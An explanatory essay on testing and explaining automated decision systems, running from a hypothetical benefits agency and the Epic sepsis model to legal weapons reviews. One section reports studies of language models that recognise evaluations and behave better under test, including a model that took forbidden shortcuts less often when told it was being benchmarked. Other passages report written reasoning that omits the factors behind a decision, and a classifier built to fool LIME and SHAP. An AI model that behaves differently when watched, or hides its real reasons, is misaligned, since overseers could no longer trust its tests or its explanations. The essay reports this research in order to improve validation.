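The simplest remedy is to state the operating conditions and use the system only within them. This works for conditions that people can check, such as the claimant's age or the type of claim. But the stated conditions may omit the difference that matters because nobody has noticed it, for example that one region's doctors write unusual reports.

Cases excluded from a test still need a decision in use. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new sepsis model in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The reported accuracy is correct for the stated conditions, but it doesn't cover these patients, whom the model was also meant to help.

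External validation can reveal differences that nobody thought to write down, but it covers only the places and times tested. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new Epic model, one of the four health systems needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. Because each site had tuned the model on its own records, the researchers were testing four slightly different versions, and a fifth site would need its own test.

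External data can also contain clues to the outcome that would not be available when the system is used. Kapoor and colleagues describe a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Many of the others gave the software text from the final judgment, which already contained the verdict. Similarly, the Epic model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis that a doctor had already suspected. In the test, the benefits agency should give its system only documents that would exist when the decision had to be made, and should include some claims filed after training ended.

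Stress tests deliberately create difficult conditions. A tester could rewrite a medical report in another doctor's style and check that the decision stays the same, then change "can sit for one hour" to "can sit all day" and check that the system takes the change into account. These tests need few new reference answers, because the tester knows how each change should affect the decision. But they cover only the changes the tester thought of. They also don't give an error rate for real use, because the tester chose the altered files for their difficulty rather than drawing them at random from new claims.

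### Recognising unfamiliar cases

Another remedy is to use software to detect files unlike the training data and send them to an official. Suppose 10% of claims are of a new kind, and the detector catches 80% of them but also diverts 5% of familiar claims. The system then decides 87.5% of all claims, made up of 85.5% that are familiar and 2% that are new. If it gets all the new claims it decides wrong, and 1% of the familiar ones, its error rate on the claims it decides is about 3.3%, compared with 10.9% without the detector.

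The 80% is hard to establish. Testers can measure how well the detector finds unfamiliar files they already have, but the next new kind of claim may look more ordinary. A detector that examines only the files will miss a change in the law, since the files look the same as before. It may also miss claimants' adaptation, because advisers are making weak claims look like the strong ones the system learned from.

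Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. For the benefits agency, it could work as follows:

1. The agency sets aside 999 files with reference answers that played no part in training.
2. For each file, it computes a score for how badly the reference answer fits the system's output. If the system gives "unable" a probability of 0.9 and that is the reference answer, the score might be 0.1.
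3. It arranges the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cut-off.
4. For a new claim, it computes a score for both "able" and "unable" and keeps every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

The result contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time. This is because the new claim's score for the correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the old scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 950. The proof does not depend on how the system works, which makes the method attractive for opaque systems. If both answers remain, an official can decide.

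The proof requires exchangeability, which means the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new illness or a court ruling breaks this assumption. If 10% of claims were of a new kind and the sets always missed the correct answer for them, the guaranteed coverage would fall from 95% to 85.5%.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all claimants, so the sets could contain the correct answer for most office workers and miss it for most roofers. Also, a set containing both answers always counts as a success. If 40% of claims receive both answers and the rest receive one, the permitted misses (5% of all claims) could all fall among the claims with one answer, and about 8% of those answers would be wrong. The agency would have to measure the error rate for single-answer claims separately.

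### Monitoring decisions in use

Because no test covers every future change, the agency needs to keep checking the system after it starts making decisions. The agency can track some figures immediately, such as the share of claims refused or the number of files from each region. A sudden change in these figures is a useful warning, but it may have a harmless cause, and the refusal rate may stay steady while wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals both increase.

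Errors are harder to track, because appeals expose only some of them and may take a year. Errors by pretrial tools are even harder to track, because a court cannot discover whether a defendant it detained would have committed a crime if released. Monitoring only the released defendants omits people whom the tool may have helped to jail by mistake.

The system can also affect the outcomes later used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert that prompts those orders may help create the outcome it predicted, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is not counted as a miss. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small at those four sites.

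For the benefits agency, the best solution is to have a panel decide a random sample of live cases again, including those that nobody appealed, without seeing the system's answers. Suppose the panel checks 50 decisions a week and raises an alarm if it finds four or more errors. If the system's error rate is 2%, the panel will raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate jumps to 10%, the panel has about a 75% chance of noticing in the first week.

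A failure that affects only a small group takes longer to find. If the error rate for the 4% of claimants who are manual workers over 55 rose from 2% to 50%, the overall rate would rise only to about 3.9%. The same alarm would go off in about 13% of weeks, so the panel would take almost eight weeks on average to notice. Sampling this group more heavily would shorten the delay, but the agency would have to know in advance which group to watch.

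An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. The agency needs enough trained officials to take over the claims while it investigates, and that becomes harder to guarantee the longer the system has done their work. Retraining produces a new S, which needs its own evidence. Regulators can approve some changes to medical devices in advance, and the developer of a safety case can update its argument as results come in. But a weapon that keeps learning in use may change before anyone has checked it.

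### Systems that recognise tests

The Volkswagen case shows why a test that a system can recognise is weak evidence. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the legal limit, although they had passed in the laboratory. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and length of the drive. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

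The road tests exposed the software by removing the signs it relied on. Repeating the official test a thousand times would not have done so, because each repetition would have triggered the software.

Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to recognise a test, but a language model may recognise one without anyone having designed it to. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report that models often say that they recognise a test and speculate about what it measures. If tests become less informative, monitoring models in use matters more. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report,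 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that Anthropic's own audit linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the test results overstate or understate how well the model behaves in use.

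A model can do better or worse in a test than in use. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

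In a smaller experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a single sentence to tell Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, and come from one artificial task. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

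The benefits agency could check whether its system decides differently when tested by giving it the same files twice, once labelled as a test and once as live claims. If none of 299 randomly chosen files received a different decision, the agency could be 95% confident that the label changed at most 1% of decisions. But the system might detect the test from something other than the label, such as old dates or unusually tidy files.

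A better test would run the system silently on live claims. Officials would make every decision as usual, and the agency would record the system's answers without showing them to anyone. The system would then be tested on the same files it would process in use, and its answers could not influence the officials or the outcomes. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. An agency that has not yet automated its decisions doesn't depend on the system in this way. A silent run cannot show how claimants and officials will adapt once the answers affect decisions, so the panel's random checks would have to continue after the system goes live.

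## What explanations and internal evidence can add

A silent run measures how often the benefits system is right on real claims, but it doesn't show why the system gives its answers. A system can be right for a reason that will stop holding when conditions change, or one that the law forbids. Evidence about its reasons can expose both problems, although many explanations of learning systems are weaker evidence than they look.

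### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't a proper ground for it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a program that used only each X-ray's source would have had an AUROC of 0.86. A similar network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers technicians place at the edge of the image. The pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but about 0.82 on X-rays from elsewhere.

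An ordinary test may not reveal which of several equally accurate models will fail in this way. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of models. Within each group, the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test cases, but their accuracy varied much more under harder conditions, such as when the test used eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

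Networks can also miss a legal condition while deciding almost every case correctly. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated a 1993 experiment on an invented benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital. Claimants had to meet six conditions, including being of pension age and living the right distance from the hospital. Networks trained on 2,400 cases decided about 99% of similar cases correctly. The researchers then wrote cases that met every condition except possibly one. The networks did about as well as guessing when the outcome depended on pension age (50% to 53% correct) or distance (50%).

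The high score was possible because ineligible claimants in the ordinary test failed about four conditions on average. A program that checked only four of the six conditions would still have been right about 99% of the time. Training on 50,000 cases raised the ordinary score to 99.8%, but scores on the two targeted tests reached only 60% to 67%. When each ineligible claimant in the 50,000 cases instead failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on the pension age test and 97.2% on the distance test.

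Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with real Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts. Networks trained on about a third of the possible combinations of facts classified around 96% or more of all combinations correctly. But when the only missing condition was that the act could be attributed to the person, the most complex network wrongly predicted liability 87.5% of the time.

These experiments used artificial cases with known rules, and "unable to work" is harder to break down into clear rules. The benefits agency could still write test claims whose outcome depends on one point, such as a claim from a 58-year-old roofer with no office experience whose back has fully healed. If the system awards the benefit anyway, it may be treating age and occupation as a substitute for illness.

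Using a forbidden ground as a shortcut is a legal problem even if it never reduces the system's accuracy. Suppose women's claims failed more often in the old files, and the system learned to count being a woman slightly against a claimant. Many of the refusals this affects might be correct, but discrimination law would still forbid counting a claimant's sex against her.

### What courts have asked for

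Houston's school district used secret software to score its teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. Katyal (2022) recounts in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that experts concluded the teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair go to trial, and the parties settled a few months later. The court did not order the software company to reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that if secret algorithms made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using them.

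The same court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for employment decisions, because the US Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. But their claim that they could not verify their scores survived. A lower error rate would not have answered that claim, since a teacher would still have had no way to find a mistake in their own score.

Katyal also describes a West Virginia case in which a woman with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court found no "ascertainable standards", because nobody had disclosed which factors the algorithm used or explained the result in her case.

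European law gives people a more specific right. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, involved a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The credit agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. This explanation evidently did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

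The court held that people subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be clear enough for them to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

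The words "actually applied" matter for learning systems because an explanation can be clear and legally respectable without describing how the system reached its answer. The benefits agency therefore needs evidence that its explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect what drove the decision.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to know a system's reasons is to use a model that people can read. The agency could train a points system that gives a claimant 10 points for being unable to sit for more than an hour, 5 for being over 55 and 5 for having no office experience, and awards the benefit at 15 points or more. The roofer would score 20. Anyone could check the total, and a lawyer could check whether each item is a ground the statute allows.

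In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. The researchers could see the asthma term and remove it, but on a test using the same hospitals' records, the model would have scored better with the term included.

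Reading a model proves which criterion it applies, but not that the criterion is right. The points system's error rate still has to be measured, and the system turns a standard into a rule. A claimant whose illness fits none of the items may be unable to work and still score no points, although the statute requires a decision on the claimant's own circumstances.

The inputs may also be opaque. If a language model turns a medical report into "unable to sit for more than an hour", people can read the final formula but can't see how the model reached the most contestable judgement. The agency would then have to test the model's reading of the reports separately.

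### Attribution after the fact

Attribution methods leave the opaque model in place and estimate how much each input contributed to an answer. LIME, a common method, makes many altered copies of a file, records the system's answer to each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the system's behaviour near that file. SHAP divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

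Suppose the system gives the average claimant a 50% probability of being unable to work. For the roofer, the probability is 70% if the system has only sitting time, 60% if it has only age, and 90% if it has both. Sitting time adds 20 percentage points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, 25. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it 15. Together they account for the 40 points between 50% and 90%.

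The result depends on how the method handles a fact withheld from the system. SHAP software usually replaces it with values from other claimants, so a different comparison group gives different numbers. The substitution can also create impossible files, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of roofing experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a classifier that decided real cases by race alone but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The methods often attributed its decisions to the harmless feature.

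An honest agency need not fear that trick, but it still has to choose its methods and comparison groups. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) point out in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that an organisation can wait for the results and then pick whichever method makes its system look least biased. The agency should therefore commit to a method before it sees the results.

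Even an accurate attribution is not a legal reason. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, shows how a lawyer would explain the outcome of a trade secrets dispute. The owner had to prove that the defendant had obtained the information improperly, while the defendant could win by proving that it was not a trade secret. The owner's security measures help to show that the information was a trade secret, and an earlier case shows why this holds even though competitors could have worked it out from the product. The defendant's bribe to an employee shows that the defendant obtained it improperly. A list of weights would add the bribe and the security measures together, so a large enough bribe could outweigh evidence that the information was public, although the bribe has no bearing on that issue.

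Attribution is most useful for finding problems to investigate. If the claimant's postcode has a large weight in hundreds of refusals, the agency should find out why. A small weight is poor evidence that the postcode doesn't matter, because the system may get the same information from the name of the claimant's doctor.

### Paired tests

A paired test gives the system two versions of the same file that differ in one legally irrelevant fact. If the decision changes, the fact may have influenced it. Suppose the agency takes 1,000 files in which the claimant's sex has no medical bearing, and makes one version of each about a woman and one about a man:

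| | Awarded as a woman | Refused as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded as a man | 870 | 30 |
| Refused as a man | 10 | 90 |

The system refuses 120 of the women and 100 of the men, a difference of two percentage points. The evidence comes from the 40 files on which the decision changed, 30 in one direction and 10 in the other. If sex made no systematic difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 450 tests. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

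As with some stress tests, the agency needs no reference answers, because the right answer must be the same for both versions. In each of the 40 pairs where the decision changed, exactly one decision is wrong, so at least 40 of the 2,000 decisions (2%) are wrong. A system with this bias could still meet the agency's 5% limit on errors.

Language models complicate the test because almost any change in wording can change their answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answers 14.9% of the time, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed them 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also re-examined an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' demographics and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained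 significant when compared with rewording.

The agency should therefore also reword each file without changing the claimant's sex. Suppose this changes 38 decisions, 19 in each direction. Changing the sex alters hardly more decisions than rewording does, but the rewording changes cancel out and the sex changes do not. The agency would miss this bias if it counted the changes without comparing their direction. Yang and colleagues also tested for direction, and found a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies. To check that the effect comes from sex and not from a particular name, the agency could repeat the test with different names, with pronouns alone and with an explicit statement of the claimant's sex.

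Sensitivity to wording also weakens the explanations given to individuals. The agency might tell the roofer that the decision would have been different if the report had said "30 minutes" instead of "an hour". If one decision in seven changes when someone rephrases a sentence, that explanation may be true only for the report's exact wording. The agency should check that it holds across several phrasings before putting it in a letter.

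A paired test covers only the facts the tester thought to change, and changing one fact leaves its proxies in place. If the system treats cleaners worse than roofers, and most cleaners are women, swapping the claimant's sex will not show it. The agency can't fix this by deleting occupation, because the statute makes work history relevant. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that organisations publish in advance a diagram of the routes by which a characteristic such as gender may and may not influence a decision. By their measure, 43% of decisions in simulated loan data changed through a forbidden direct route when the diagram included that route. When they left the route out, the figure was 1.2%, the same as in data with no bias. The method's results therefore depend on the diagram being right, and someone with legal authority has to decide which routes are allowed.

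### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like the explanation that courts want. To test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers can change something that affects the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

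*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Adding a sentence about the applicant belonging to a minority religion to 2,500 loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable when refusing one application and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other.

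A tribunal that read only the refusal would have seen a proper reason. The researchers found the omission because they could run the same application twice. Such omissions are not universal, and Arcuschin and colleagues set aside many other factors because the models did cite them.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to check this way. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

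Written reasoning is therefore better at showing that a system used an unlawful ground than at showing that it didn't. If the benefits system writes that it doubts a claimant because of her religion, the agency has good evidence of an unlawful ground, but reasoning that never mentions religion gives it little evidence that religion played no part.

An official's stated reasons, like a machine's, may be rationalisations, and courts usually review them without investigating what was going on in the official's head. A tribunal can review a machine's reasons in the same way, by checking whether they fit the file and justify the result. This exposes misread reports and mistakes of law, but it cannot detect a forbidden ground behind a respectable reason. The agency can look for one by running thousands of paired tests on the system, which it could never do with an official, so it may be fair to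 ask more of the machine.

### Internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model. When running, a language model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

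The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or understandable descriptions, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not state this in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used another technique to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning steps that never appear in its output.

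The benefits agency could use such a tool to choose which paired tests to run. If descriptions of the model's activity on refused claims repeatedly referred to the claimant as foreign, the agency could change the nationality in those files and see whether the decisions changed. The descriptions alone would not prove that nationality had affected the decisions, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The agency would also need access to the model's activations, which a commercial supplier may refuse to give.

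Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but its team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. If a model's developer, with full access, cannot yet rely mainly on these tools, a tribunal should not treat their output as proof of why a claim failed.

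### Is validated accuracy enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that demanding explanations from medical AI could lead to deaths if it meant choosing less accurate systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. The same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand. She reasoned that an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.

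Rudin also argued that readable models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured features. One example was a rule for predicting rearrest that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicted rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule is short enough for a defendant to contest, and a lawyer can see that it uses sex as a factor. The argument is harder to apply to medical reports and photographs, because their meaningful features have to be extracted first.

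London's argument is stronger where the law demands only a correct result. A patient with sepsis needs an accurate alert more than a readable one. But the comparison with drugs requires evidence of similar quality, and regulators usually expect controlled trials of a drug. The comparison is also limited because a court ruling can change the right answer to a benefit claim overnight, but not how aspirin acts on the body. Knowing a system's reasons helps predict which changes will make it fail. The agency should at least try to build a readable model, because if it does equally well on the same files, there is little reason to choose an opaque one.

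Accuracy is not enough where the law demands proper reasons. The system that was biased against women, for example, stayed within its 5% limit. Readable models provide the best evidence here because they show every ground at once, but they are not always necessary. If the law forbids a few named grounds, large paired tests can show that those grounds rarely change a decision. If it requires certain grounds, tests like those of Steging and colleagues can show whether the system responds to each one. Neither kind of test gives the roofer an explanation, so where the law also requires reasons to be given, separate evidence is needed that the explanations are faithful.

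Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern with opaque systems owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected, because citizens must be able to tell whether they are being governed legitimately. On this view, a confidential validation study would be inadequate even if every claimant had received a good letter. Publishing the test results would help, but citizens would still have to trust that the agency had tested for the right things. With a published points system, they could examine the criterion themselves.

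Where the law requires a particular person to decide, a model doesn't meet the requirement just by being accurate or readable. The agency also needs to test whether a readable model makes the official's review more meaningful. In a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. When the agency tests its officials with planted errors, it should show the explanation to only half of them and compare how many errors each half catches.

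## Legal reviews of weapons

International law requires states to check a new weapon before they use it, because an army cannot reverse a strike. A benefits agency, by contrast, can test its system on live claims without acting on the results before relying on it, and it can later pay a claimant it wrongly refused. States agreed to the weapons check in 1977, when people still chose almost every target. The check is harder to carry out for a weapon that recognises targets itself.

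### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article prescribes no procedure or standard of proof. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026) in *Winning by the Rules*.

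Some rules ban weapons because of what they are. Treaties prohibit poison gas and blinding lasers, and more general rules prohibit any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or that nobody can aim at a particular military target.

Other rules govern the use of lawful weapons. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The proportionality rule bans excessive civilian harm. The rules on precautions require attackers to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

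### A review step by step

Suppose an army wants to buy drones that circle over an area for up to an hour and attack any tank their software recognises. The office running the project sends the reviewing lawyer a description of the drone and its warhead, the damage and injuries it causes, the targets it is meant for and where it will be used, along with the operators' instructions and the test results. Because the software learned from data, the file should also identify the exact software version and describe the cases used to train and test it.

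The lawyer first checks whether any specific ban covers the weapon. An ordinary explosive warhead, for example, raises no problem under the treaties on gas or lasers. The lawyer then applies the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can aim. The lawyer judges a weapon by its normal, expected use, since a soldier could use almost any weapon to commit a crime.

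The lawyer can approve the drone, reject it, ask for design changes or more tests, or approve it with conditions, such as use only in open country, away from main roads and for at most an hour. These conditions are the C in the claim about system S, and the approval means little if the tests took place under quite different ones.

Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* that a review should also help inform commanders how they can use AI lawfully. That would make the conditions one of the review's most useful products, because a commander who knows only that lawyers approved the drone may launch it over a motorway.

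### From a weapon's nature to its performance

A soldier with a rifle decides whether the person in the sights is a fighter, so a lawyer reviewing the rifle only has to check whether the bullet goes where the soldier aims it. The drone's software makes that decision itself. The lawyer William Boothby argued in 2018 that the review of such a weapon should therefore cover the rules on targeting as well as the usual rules on weapons. In practice, the reviewing lawyer then needs to know how often the software is wrong about who is a fighter.

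Whether the drones are lawful to use in a given place depends partly on how many civilian vehicles are there, even if their error rate is good. Suppose they recognise 95% of tanks and mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, they would attack on average 19 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about 1% of their attacks would be on civilian vehicles. With the same error rates near a town with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, they would attack on average 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of their attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

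To keep attacks on civilian vehicles to 5% of all attacks near the town, the drones could mistake at most one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a target. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles without a mistake. Keeping the drones out of the town may be easier than collecting that evidence.

The law does not specify how accurate the drones must be. In 2012 Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson described three standards for human attackers. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that the target was military, at least two states had told their forces to be reasonably certain, and a handbook on rules of engagement called for identification by sight or certain technical means. None of these translates directly into an error rate. A drone has no beliefs, but a commander can reasonably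 believe that it will find only tanks in a particular valley if tests in similar valleys support this.

Other writers have proposed that a weapon should perform at least as well as a trained human operator, or that the required reliability should depend on the consequences of failure. The second proposal fits the drones better, because the principle of distinction prohibits bombing a civilian bus but does not prohibit missing a tank.

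For proportionality, the lawyer doesn't have reliable answers to score the drones against, because hundreds of academics and officers failed to agree on what harm is excessive. The lawyer can avoid this problem by approving the drones only for places where a commander can judge the likely civilian harm before launch. This also partly answers the argument that only a person may weigh civilian lives. The tests have to show that the drones stay within the approved area and time, which is much easier to check than a judgement about excessive harm. They also have to show that a drone breaks off its attack if a bus stops beside the tank, because the commander assumed that no bus was there when judging the likely harm.

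### Three American processes

In the United States, people use "weapons review" for three different processes, which Wood and Hamilton distinguish. Directive 5000.01, the Defense Department's general policy on buying equipment, requires a law of war review, in which lawyers judge whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review whether some autonomous weapons satisfy the department's own policy. The third process, test and evaluation, establishes what the weapon can do. The lawyers and senior officials depend on these tests because they don't measure anything themselves.

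*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design leaves commanders an appropriate level of human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans are adequate. They also check that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

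The directive exempts several kinds of weapons with autonomous functions from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The tank-hunting drones therefore need the senior review if they search for any tank, but not if they can only pursue a formation that an operator has chosen.

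Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on instructions as well as engineering. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are classed as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Such a restriction may work well, but it is weaker evidence than a design that makes autonomous attacks impossible, because a commander under pressure can change an instruction faster than an engineer can change the weapon.

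The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), such a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The legal review is therefore probably still required after a waiver, although the senior officials might no longer have to confirm that it is finished before the weapon goes into use.

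### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive stated that testing, training and related measures "will ensure" that these weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The 2023 directive replaced "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence".

Michael Horowitz, the official who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the directive did not radically change the policy, but called it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The change of wording was incomplete, since the directive's chapter on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that the weapons function as anticipated.

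The new wording is more accurate, because no finite test can ensure how a weapon will behave. But it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing missions, but does not state what level is acceptable. It therefore gives no value for either p or c, the terms used for the benefits agency.

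The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea endangers far fewer civilians than a drone over a town. As with the benefits system, each project should set its own p and c before testing begins, and the department should tell the reviewing lawyer what they are.

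The directive is due to change again. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department, now also called the Department of War, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

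It is therefore too early to say what the revision changes. The memorandum requires the revision to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The broader policy aims to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping testing rigorous. Removing duplicated paperwork would serve both aims, but shortening the tests would serve only the first and leave lawyers with less evidence to answer the same legal question.

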